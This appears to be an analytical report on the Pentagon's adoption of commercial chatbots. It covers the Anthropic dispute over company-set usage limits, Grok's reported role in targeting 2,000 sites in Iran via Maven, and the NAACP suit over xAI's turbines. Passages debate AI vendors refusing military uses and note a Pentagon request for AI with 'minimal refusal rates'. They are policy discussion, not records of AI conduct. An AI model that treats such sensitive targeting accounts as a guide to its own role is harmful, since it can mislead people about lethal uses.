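Supporters of the Pentagon's position argue first from accountability, since voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary or cut off funding, but nobody elected the head of an AI company. In April, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche wrote that "military authority and operational control" belong to the commander-in-chief and the department. AFPI added that a supplier creates a risk for operations, even if it never intends sabotage, when it can withhold or alter a critical technology or attach conditions to it.

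This argument is strong in practice as well as in principle. If every supplier set its own forbidden uses, an officer with three chatbots might have to follow three sets of private rules, and a company could add new ones for political reasons. The military already has to obey the Constitution, surveillance law and its own directives. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

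The word "lawful" is the weak point. Government lawyers are usually the first to decide what it means, and their advice may stay secret. Some of the most important rules, including the one on autonomous weapons, are policies that the Pentagon can change without asking Congress.

One argument for company limits is that developers understand how their models behave. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". A company that expects its model to misidentify people has a good reason not to sell it for choosing whom to kill, just as an aircraft maker would not approve flights its planes could not survive. People under surveillance have no part in the contract and may never learn what happened to them, so a company's refusal in advance may be their only protection. The Pentagon also remains free to buy from another company.

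That freedom limits what any one company can achieve. After Anthropic refused, other suppliers took over its work, some on looser terms. A company can also drop its own limits when its leaders or finances change, and the public would have no vote on that either.

If surveillance law is out of date, as Amodei argued, a promise to obey it does not fix the problem, and a contract fixes the problem for only one supplier. This is the best reason for Congress to write the rules. Congress could require a human decision before a weapon uses force, or restrict how agencies use AI to analyze data on Americans. Such rules would bind every supplier, so no company would lose business by being more careful than its competitors. They would also be public, unlike most of OpenAI's contract, and harder to change. OpenAI and the Pentagon improved their surveillance terms within days of announcing them, but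 this also showed how quickly two parties can alter private rules.

However, Congress is slow, and AI models change every few months. Statutes also leave room for argument about their meaning, as the two Anthropic cases show. A reasonable compromise would be for Congress to set a few firm minimum limits and let companies refuse more uses without government punishment. For now, the limits on military AI depend largely on Pentagon policy and on contracts that outsiders cannot read in full.

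### Avoiding one supplier while excluding another

The Pentagon said offering several models would prevent "vendor lock". Gizmodo called this "an interesting concern given its ongoing feud with Anthropic". The concern is compatible with the feud, though, because having three suppliers makes it easier to leave any one of them. Officials could cite Anthropic as an example of the danger, because it was the only major AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems when the two sides fell out.

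Leaving Anthropic took the Pentagon months. The chief information officer's 180-day period ended at the start of September. On 11 September, more than six months after Hegseth's announcement, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department was close to moving the last of its classified AI work. The Pentagon could replace a major supplier, but only slowly, which supports the case for having several from the start.

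The exclusion still weakens the Pentagon's argument. Several suppliers offer good protection against a technical failure or a price rise at one of them, but they offer less choice over terms if the Pentagon accepts only companies that agree to the same ones. Trade associations for government contractors also told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. If companies conclude that they could also lose customers outside the military over a contract disagreement, some may decide not to sell to the Pentagon at all, leaving it with fewer suppliers.

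The government has not cut off all dealings with Anthropic, either. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the label in court, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos. News reports cited in Lin's order said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy it.

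## Whether the two chatbots are "weapons of war"

The Western Journal, a conservative American news site, used the phrase "weapons of war" in a September 2026 headline about the Pentagon's new chatbots. The article's text was not available, but the phrase is worth testing because it goes further than most descriptions of the launch and because a version of Grok has played a part in real strikes.

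The Western Journal had used much plainer language nine months earlier in *Elon Musk's AI Company Confirms Deal With War Department*. That article covered the December 2025 agreement to bring Grok to GenAI.mil, mostly in the words of the Pentagon and xAI. It reported that staff would use Grok in "daily workflows" with sensitive unclassified information, and that xAI was also selling its products to civilian agencies. It did not present Grok as a weapon. In June 2026, between the two articles, a Pentagon official disclosed that the military had used Grok in the war with Iran.

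A weapon, in the ordinary sense, is something people use to kill, injure or destroy. Armies also use trucks, radios and payroll software, which hardly anyone calls weapons. Most people would count a radar that guides a missile as part of a weapon, but not a spreadsheet that tracks the missile's spare parts. Tools that help people decide what to attack are harder to classify. Whether a chatbot counts as a weapon depends largely on how directly its answers inform a decision to use force.

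### The uses the Pentagon names

Officials mostly describe office work, with Grok used for market research and supply chains, and ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration. The vaguer parts of the announcements sound more military. The Department of War wrote that Grok would help the armed forces "execute missions faster and with greater precision", and the release ends with a reference to "warfighter mission sets and decision superiority". Free Press Journal listed "mission operations" among the things the two chatbots support. In its statement on the December agreement, xAI promised Grok for "both Enterprise AI and critical mission use cases", where "Enterprise" means the kind of work any large organization has to do.

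Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has encouraged people to associate GenAI.mil with war since it opened. 404 Media's *Pete Hegseth Says the Pentagon's New Chatbot Will Make America 'More Lethal'* contrasted his description of the site as "the future of American warfare" with what the Pentagon had opened, a way for staff to use Gemini with some sensitive but unclassified data. Anyone who called the chatbots weapons could reasonably cite Hegseth's own description.

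The office that runs GenAI.mil classifies it as enterprise work rather than warfighting. The office's head, Cameron Stanley, sorted the department's main AI projects into warfighting, intelligence and enterprise work in a May 2026 statement to a House subcommittee (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). The warfighting projects include Swarm Forge, which develops semi-autonomous swarms, and Ender's Foundry, a simulator for working out new tactics.

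### What Impact Level 5 keeps out

Staff may not put secret or top secret information into GenAI.mil because its Level 5 accreditation does not cover it. That rules out much of what a targeting team works with, such as intercepted communications, spy satellite images and plans for future strikes. This restriction is the best practical reason to doubt that the two chatbots are choosing targets.

But the accreditation does not limit how staff can use the chatbots' answers, so the official's reply to NOTUS about certification did not settle whether staff could use them for targeting. An officer could ask ChatGPT Mil which bridges near a foreign port can carry heavy vehicles, and it could answer from public sources alone. That answer could help in planning an attack, even though the officer had entered no classified information.

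The limit on classified information may not last, either. *AI AND THE DOD*, a post by the blogger garymarklevin, reproduces what appears to be text from the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, under which GenAI.mil is supposed to offer models such as Gemini and Grok at Level 5 "and above". If the Pentagon extends the site to secret networks, people will have to reconsider whether the chatbots are weapons of war, even if the chatbots look the same to users.

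### Operations orders, doctrine and the law of war

Staff use AI for some work that is much closer to combat than filling out travel forms. For example, the XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to help write an operations order for an exercise. A commander uses an operations order to tell units what to do, when to do it and what support they will have.

Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division described the process in more detail for the Modern War Institute. At a training center in Louisiana, the brigade's staff talked through their plan for twenty minutes while a transcription tool recorded them. The intelligence and fire support officers added details about their own areas (fire support means artillery, air strikes and similar help for ground troops). Thirty minutes later, an AI tool trained on the structure of Army operations orders had turned the transcript into a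 first draft. The tool may not have been on GenAI.mil, but a general-purpose chatbot could plausibly do the same task.

In this example, the officers made the plan and the AI wrote it up, which is clerical work. If the draft had the wrong coordinates for an artillery strike and nobody noticed, troops could shell the wrong place. But a human clerk could make the same mistake, so it would be odd to call the tool a weapon for that reason. Both examples also come from training. Orders for a real war would normally be classified, so staff could not write them on GenAI.mil as it is now.

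Writing Army doctrine is further from the battlefield. Task & Purpose reported that the staff who write it had started with CamoGPT, an older military chatbot, and were now using commercial tools on GenAI.mil. They use AI to come up with ideas, correct grammar and analyze reports from exercises. Doctrine influences how soldiers fight for years after it comes out, but people have plenty of time to correct a bad draft before anyone acts on it.

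The most difficult case is legal advice. Stanley told the subcommittee that agents on GenAI.mil were replacing static manuals with "real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict", which covers whom and what soldiers may attack. A soldier who uses such an agent to study for a course endangers no one, but if a unit asks it during an operation whether they may fire on a building, the answer comes very close to a decision to use force, and a wrong answer stated confidently could kill civilians. Stanley did not say which use he meant. He testified before ChatGPT and Grok joined the site, but staff could now build similar agents with ChatGPT's custom GPTs.

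### Stanley's declaration about the strikes on Iran

The strongest evidence for the phrase "weapons of war" comes from a sworn declaration that Stanley signed on 15 June 2026. Government lawyers attached it to the Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), a filing in a lawsuit over the power supply for xAI's data centers. Their memorandum quotes Stanley on Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran, and credits Grok with helping U.S. forces "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours".

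Stanley said this showed the efficiency "made possible by the Grok Gov Model", the name he used for the military's version of Grok. He also described Grok as one of only three models suitable for "mission-critical operations" across secret and top secret networks.

Grok did this work through the Maven Smart System, which combines military data on one screen and helps commanders and their staff coordinate targeting. The system grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 as an attempt to use AI to find possible threats in drone video. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) quotes Stanley as writing that Grok supports "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment" in Maven. Recruitment is ordinary office work, but if Grok helped staff select or prepare targets, it was reasonable to call it part of a weapon system.

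It is unclear what Grok did for those 2,000 targets. Terrill noted that Stanley did not elaborate on how operators used it in combat. Grok might have summarized intelligence reports, searched databases, suggested munitions or drafted documents for an officer to approve. Suggesting a target is much closer to using a weapon than summarizing a maintenance report is, but both could make a strike campaign more efficient.

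Stanley said Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write) a day on the top secret network, which he put at about 1.5 billion words. Maven has just over 50,000 users, so that is an average of nearly 30,000 words a day for each of them. This is heavy use of AI, but the figure doesn't show how much of it was for targeting or how much of the text went through Grok.

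### How much credit belongs to Grok

Accounts of the declaration differ on what "enabled" the strikes. In the memorandum, the Department of Justice credited Grok, adding "through the Department's Maven Smart Systems" in brackets. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, also credited Grok. But Arab News' *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quoted Stanley as crediting Maven, and the news site Spill reported his phrase as "MSS workflows", meaning work done in the Maven Smart System. The difference matters because Maven includes a lot of technology besides Grok.

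Stanley's May testimony, which did not mention Grok, supports the more modest reading. He told Congress that Maven and the War Data Platform, which supplies data for military operations, had helped U.S. forces strike more than 13,000 targets. He attributed the gains partly to new sources of signals intelligence, equipment installed closer to the fighting and engineers who had worked alongside troops for years.

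A month later, Stanley wrote a declaration supporting an effort to end a lawsuit against Grok's maker. He made it under oath, so it deserves more weight than a press release, but he had a reason to emphasize Grok's importance. Laura Thoms of Earthjustice, which represents the plaintiffs, said the government's intervention "isn't about national security", according to Mississippi Free Press (2026). She objects to the government's motives, which does not contradict what Stanley wrote about the strikes.

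The timing raises another doubt. Terrill placed the 2,000 strikes in the first four days of combat, but Spill pointed out that the declaration gives no specific dates for the technology's use. The campaign began in February, when Anthropic was still the only major AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems. Arab News reported that Maven initially ran on Claude. In March, Warren was still writing about what could happen "if Grok is given sensitive military information".

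If Terrill's dates are right, the Pentagon either connected Grok to Maven very quickly or had already been using it there without saying so. Another possibility is that Claude did some of the work later credited to Grok. Knowing when Grok went live in Maven would help settle this.

### "Used", "helped direct" and "helped fire"

Headlines about the declaration differed in how active a role they gave Grok. Arab News wrote that Grok "was used in strikes", which is about the most that Stanley's words support. The headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* could suggest that Grok was giving instructions, although the article explained that the filing did not describe it as making battlefield decisions independently. Iran Herald's *Musks Grok AI helped fire 2,000 missiles at Iran*, a reprint from the Russian state broadcaster RT, gave Grok the most active role.

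Firing a missile means launching it, and nothing in the quoted parts of the declaration suggests that Grok launched anything. "Missiles" is also narrower than Stanley's word "munitions", which includes bombs and shells.

However, this is only a partial defense of Grok. Someone who picks the wrong target can do as much harm as the person who fires the weapon, and may be more to blame. If Grok recommended targets and busy officers approved them with little checking, it had considerable influence even though humans fired every weapon. If it only tidied up reports, "helped direct" would be an exaggeration too.

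### Whether this is the Grok on GenAI.mil

Grok for Government joined GenAI.mil eleven weeks after Stanley signed his declaration, so staff could not have used that product for the strikes he described. The table compares the two, using the August release, the June filing, Terrill's report and Stanley's testimony.

| | Grok for Government on GenAI.mil | Grok Gov Model in Maven |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Sensitive but unclassified | Classified, up to top secret |
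| Uses officials name | Market research, supply chain management | Targeting, intelligence, readiness, recruitment |
| Possible users | More than 3 million eligible staff | Just over 50,000 Maven users |
| In use | Since 31 August 2026 | Before 15 June 2026 |

The underlying model may still be the same. Common Dreams quoted Stanley as writing that the military "relies on derivatives" of xAI's commercial products, which could cover both versions. He also warned that "many tools" used by military and civilian staff would suffer if the Pentagon could not keep deploying and upgrading the Grok Gov Model. The model therefore seems to have uses well beyond Maven, and GenAI.mil could be one of them.

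A shared model would be relevant to Grok's reliability, since a flaw in one version might appear in the other, but it would not make the office version a weapon. Grok is close to the use of force in Maven because it is connected to target data and to people who plan strikes. It has neither connection when someone uses it to compare suppliers on GenAI.mil.

There is less evidence for calling ChatGPT Mil a weapon of war. Stanley's declaration is about Grok, so it can't by itself support a headline that calls both chatbots weapons. Nobody appears to have published a comparable official account of ChatGPT's role in strikes.

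### The May 2026 agreements for classified networks

OpenAI and SpaceX also supply AI to the Pentagon outside GenAI.mil, under arrangements more closely tied to combat. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense reported that Oracle joined later that day.

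The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which hold secret information, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for more highly classified systems. The Pentagon said the technology would "augment warfighter decision-making" and help make the military an "AI-first fighting force". DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the companies agreed to "lawful operational use", which covers much more than paperwork.

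An agreement doesn't show that a company's AI is already in use, let alone in combat. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were on contract and others were still finalizing the details. The eight companies also differ in what they do, since OpenAI and Google make leading models while Oracle is better known for databases and cloud computing. In September, Vincent reported early deployments of frontier models tuned for the military.

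These agreements are easy to confuse with the August launch because they involve some of the same companies and the Pentagon describes both in similar language. The phrase "decision superiority", for instance, appears in both the May announcement and the August release about Grok. A report that mentions ChatGPT, Grok and classified networks in one paragraph could lead readers to think that three million people now have a targeting tool.

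Outsiders know even less about the classified tools than about GenAI.mil. In a July letter about the May agreements, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) said that Congress and the public lack information about "how these tools are used at all".

### Where the phrase fits, and what could settle the rest

On the available evidence, "weapons of war" is a fair, if loose, description of Maven when staff use it to attack targets. It may also fit Grok's role there, depending on what Grok did. The term is misleading for ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on GenAI.mil, although their guidance on the law of armed conflict could become an exception if troops rely on it during operations. Whether the term fits the other AI on classified networks depends on what the AI is used for, since some uses, such as scheduling repairs, are office work even on a secret network.

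Maven's records would be the most useful evidence on Grok because they should show when the Pentagon connected the two systems, what staff asked Grok to do and how often they accepted its suggestions. Much of this is probably classified, but the Pentagon's inspector general or a congressional committee could examine it and publish a summary. The Pentagon requires its lawyers to review new weapons before the military uses them. Any such review of Maven with Grok would show whether the department considers the combination a weapon.

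The contracts and user rules for GenAI.mil would show whether the Pentagon forbids using it for targeting or merely doesn't expect it. Some such records become public. The Intercept sued for documents about the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and Biddle (2026) described them a week after the launch in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*.

Biddle (2026) reported in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the same lawsuit revealed the military had wanted an AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". This can support either view of the chatbots, because fewer refusals make a chatbot more useful for routine military work but also easier to use for planning an attack. Contracts therefore need to be read alongside evidence of how people use the tools. The Pentagon could provide some of that evidence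 by publishing a breakdown of the tasks staff use GenAI.mil for, without releasing anyone's prompts.

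## Links to the Trump administration's AI and data center program

In its release on Grok for Government, the Pentagon wrote that the launch "supports the White House's AI Action Plan" and marked a milestone in the Pentagon's own AI strategy. The release did not mention data centers, but other documents connect them with military AI, including a court filing that concerns Grok in particular. President Trump also defended data centers on the day of the launch, but that looks like a coincidence.

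### The AI Action Plan and the Pentagon's strategy

The Trump administration published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. Quiroz-Gutierrez's report quoted the plan's call to "aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" and described the launch as part of Hegseth's effort to bring AI into daily work, but didn't discuss data centers. ClearanceJobs linked the launch more loosely to the Pentagon's continuing AI "push".

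Fortune left out the rest of the plan's sentence, which adds that the military's use of AI should be secure and reliable. The plan's military section covers office work as well as combat. It calls on the Pentagon to list the tasks it most wants to automate and to arrange priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. The infrastructure chapter also calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. GenAI.mil fits the part about office work well, but the site did not exist when the plan came out, and the plan did not call for the Pentagon to buy any particular chatbot.

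Hegseth set out the Pentagon's strategy, which is mostly about speed, in his January 2026 speech at SpaceX. According to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth gave the chief AI office 30 days to decide how to measure the pace of deployment, and wanted reports at least monthly after that. The military services also had 30 days to list the data they held. Hegseth promised "the world's leading AI models on every unclassified and classified network", so ChatGPT and Grok on GenAI.mil are a small part of his plan.

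Hegseth made the clearest official link between military AI and data centers in the same speech. He said the Pentagon would "invest heavily" in computing power and draw on private money, and that Trump had ordered it "to build data centers on military land". Hegseth was probably referring to a July 2025 order under which the Pentagon leases land on its bases to developers. Lopez reported that he named several companies as possible partners. None of this shows that GenAI.mil needs the new data centers, and staff had already been using Gemini on the site for a month when Hegseth spoke.

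A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 is closer to the official case for the launch. In it, Trump blamed earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", according to a Department of Justice court filing. Twelve weeks later, the Pentagon used the same reasoning, without citing the memorandum, when it said that adding Grok would help eliminate "vendor lock".

### Trump's defense of data centers

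Trump argued for data centers at least three times in the weeks around the launch. In a radio interview with his former lawyer Michael Cohen, recorded on 19 August and aired on 23 August, he said communities that rejected them were "making a mistake", because the projects bring jobs and "tremendous tax revenue". Deutscher (2026), in *Trump defends AI data center buildout amid pushback*, pointed out that most of the jobs are temporary. OpenAI expects its planned Ohio campus to create 35,000 construction jobs over six years, but only about 2,500 long-term jobs.

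On 31 August, the day ChatGPT and Grok joined GenAI.mil, Trump wrote on Truth Social that communities should refuse data centers only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor". He called the industry a "Golden Goose" and said China "could not be happier with this anti Data Center movement", according to International Business Times' *Trump Warns Cities Against Rejecting Data Centers* (2026). Two weeks later, Weiss (2026) reported in *Trump*, an article for the conservative site RedState, the president's claim that a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centers only helps China.

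The quoted parts of the 31 August post are about jobs, taxes and China, and do not mention the Pentagon or its chatbots. Trump had made much the same argument in the radio interview, and data centers had become an issue in the November midterm elections, so he had reasons unrelated to the Pentagon to post about them that week.

Trump was answering objections about electricity, water, household bills and power grid reliability. In July, New York became the first state to halt data center construction, and in August Pennsylvania imposed new environmental rules. The critics included Republicans such as Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, who ordered a pause on new projects because he was worried about the grid. A few hours before Trump's interview aired, Abbott said data center operators had got "the backlash they deserve".

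Trump's point about China has some merit. AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power, and if enough states refused to host it, American companies would have to build less or wait longer. But Trump also wrote that "plenty of other places" want data centers. If so, a town that rejects one mostly sends it somewhere else, and China gains little. A pause across a state as large as Texas is a more serious obstacle. The argument also doesn't address residents' worries about water or electricity bills.

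Trump answered more directly in the radio interview, saying that AI companies were "making their own power plants". Such plants can reduce demand on the public grid, but people who live nearby may have to breathe their exhaust. In July, the Environmental Protection Agency exempted data center power plants from its Acid Rain Program, Deutscher reported.

### What the NAACP says about xAI's turbines

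xAI has built its own power supply for a group of data centers called Colossus, near Memphis, Tennessee. Only the first of the three draws a steady supply from the grid, according to Measured AI, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. The other two rely on a gas plant that xAI built across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

The civil rights organization NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary, MZX Tech, over the plant in April 2026. They say the companies began installing gas turbines there in August 2025 without the permits that the Clean Air Act requires. There were at least 27 turbines by the time of the lawsuit, and the NAACP estimates they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, each year (complaint summarized in Stan (2026), *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The NAACP also alleges that the turbines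 can release fine particles and formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, near communities of color, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI 'Colossus' Data Center*. Its lawyers wrote in Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* that homes, schools and churches are nearby.

The plant has grown since then. In June, Mississippi Free Press' *Trump administration backs xAI in Southaven air pollution lawsuit* (2026) reported that the NAACP counted 57 turbines and that some residents had filed a separate suit over the noise. By October, the NAACP's lawyers were saying that the plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). The extra turbines probably explain most of the increase. Both emissions figures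 are estimates of what the plant could emit, and the actual pollution may be lower.

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls, and to impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. It isn't asking the court to close the data centers, but a long stoppage could have much the same effect on the two that depend on the plant.

xAI has a reasonable defense, at least against the fines. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it did not need permits, because the turbines sat on trailers and would each stay for less than a year. xAI says it relied on that advice. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, also supports the plant. He has said that xAI is generating its own power to protect local residents from rate increases, the Daily Herald reported. But a turbine on a trailer pollutes the air as much as one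 on a concrete base, and the regulator's advice does not protect the people who live nearby.

### Why the Justice Department intervened

On 15 June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and end it. Its lawyers wrote that the NAACP "threatens American national, economic, and energy security" by trying to cut off power for AI that supports military operations. They attached Cameron Stanley's declaration about Grok's role in the strikes on Iran. According to Terrill, Stanley also argued that without the plant, xAI would have less capacity to train future versions of Grok, making it harder for the Pentagon to "keep pace with adversaries".

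The June filing links military AI to a particular power plant. The government's lawyers also cited Trump's January 2025 order on American "global AI dominance", which called for the AI Action Plan. The Pentagon cited that plan when it launched Grok on GenAI.mil. The government has therefore defended the turbines and promoted the chatbot as parts of one policy, though the filing's account of Grok's military uses does not name GenAI.mil.

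Kanu reported that the department wanted courts to consider the White House's policy of encouraging AI infrastructure. In its legal argument, the department went further and told the judge that she had no role in reviewing the government's reasons. Under that argument, the government could end a pollution case against any company, including one that does no work for the military. Ann Carlson, a law professor at UCLA, told the Daily Herald that this was "particularly audacious".

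The government's best argument is that the Clean Air Act gives federal and state regulators the main responsibility for enforcement, even though it also lets private groups sue polluters. Almost all the money from any fines would go to the U.S. Treasury, so the NAACP would be enforcing a public law more than recovering its own losses. Elected officials have to weigh pollution against jobs, energy and defense, and both the federal government and Mississippi decided not to act. The government can block a private suit by bringing its own case, but the Department of Justice objected that this would force it to prosecute a company it had chosen to leave alone.

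The NAACP's best answer is that Congress allowed these suits for cases like this one, in which regulators do not act. If the government could dismiss any suit it disliked, people would lose the right to sue when they most needed it. Grok's military value also does not justify running the turbines without permits or pollution controls, because xAI could install the controls and keep training Grok.

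SpaceX's rental of computing power to other companies also weakens the claim that Grok needs every turbine. SpaceX disclosed in its stock market listing documents, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing power at two of the Colossus data centers. The Pentagon was removing Anthropic's products at the time. Measured AI estimated that xAI rents out more than half of Colossus, including the whole of the data center with grid power. If the turbines stopped, SpaceX could take some of that capacity back for Grok. It would lose a lot of income and might have to give customers 90 days' notice, but lost profit is different from a threat to national security.

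### Where the case stands

Judge Debra Brown of the federal court for northern Mississippi has ruled against both the government and xAI. Some of the dates below come from The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026).

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 14 April | The NAACP sues xAI and MZX Tech |
| 6 May | The NAACP asks the court to stop the turbines while the case continues |
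| 15 June | The Justice Department asks to join the case and dismiss it |
| 18 September | The government appeals before Brown has ruled on its request |
| 19 October | Brown lets the government join, but not dismiss the case |
| 30 October | Brown refuses xAI's own request to dismiss the case |

In the 19 October ruling, Brown found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Clean Air Act that would let the government end a private suit by itself. The appeals court had already refused to put the case on hold. Within days of the ruling, the government filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government can end the suit, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

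The 30 October ruling damaged xAI's main defense. Brown held that the turbines are not exempt from permits as "mobile sources", and that the state regulator's view did not bind her. She also rejected xAI's argument that private suits under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional, Stan reported.

In early November the case was still going ahead, and Brown had not decided whether xAI broke the law. The court had scheduled a hearing for 24 August on the NAACP's request to stop the turbines while the case continued, but it is unclear whether it took place.

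### Whether the chatbots on GenAI.mil depend on the disputed plant

Companies need data centers both to train AI models and to run them, so the two chatbots could depend on the Southaven plant for either purpose.

ChatGPT Mil has no known connection to it. The service runs in a government cloud, according to OpenAI, which trains its own models.

Nobody has said publicly where Grok for Government runs. It is probably in a government cloud too, given its Level 5 accreditation, but xAI could in principle have set up an approved environment in one of its own data centers.

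Some reports place the military's Grok at the disputed sites. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI* refers to a "Grok model running at Colossus 2", and Measured AI wrote that two of the data centers run classified work for the government. In setting out the facts of the case, the Justice Department's lawyers wrote only that the turbines power data centers that "support the Grok artificial-intelligence platform", which could refer to training alone. Stanley warned about deploying the military version as well as upgrading it, so he may have meant that some of it runs at those sites, but he was describing work on classified networks, which GenAI.mil is not part of.

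There is better evidence that Colossus 2 is used to train Grok. SpaceX told investors in May that it was training Grok 5, the next major version, there. If Brown ordered the turbines shut down, Pentagon staff could probably still use Grok on GenAI.mil the next day, but they might wait longer for a better model.

Gemini may also be connected to Colossus. In June, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 chips from xAI to expand Gemini's capacity, according to Measured AI. Google has not said that it would use them for the government version. The Pentagon could clear up most of the uncertainty about all three chatbots by naming the cloud provider for each.
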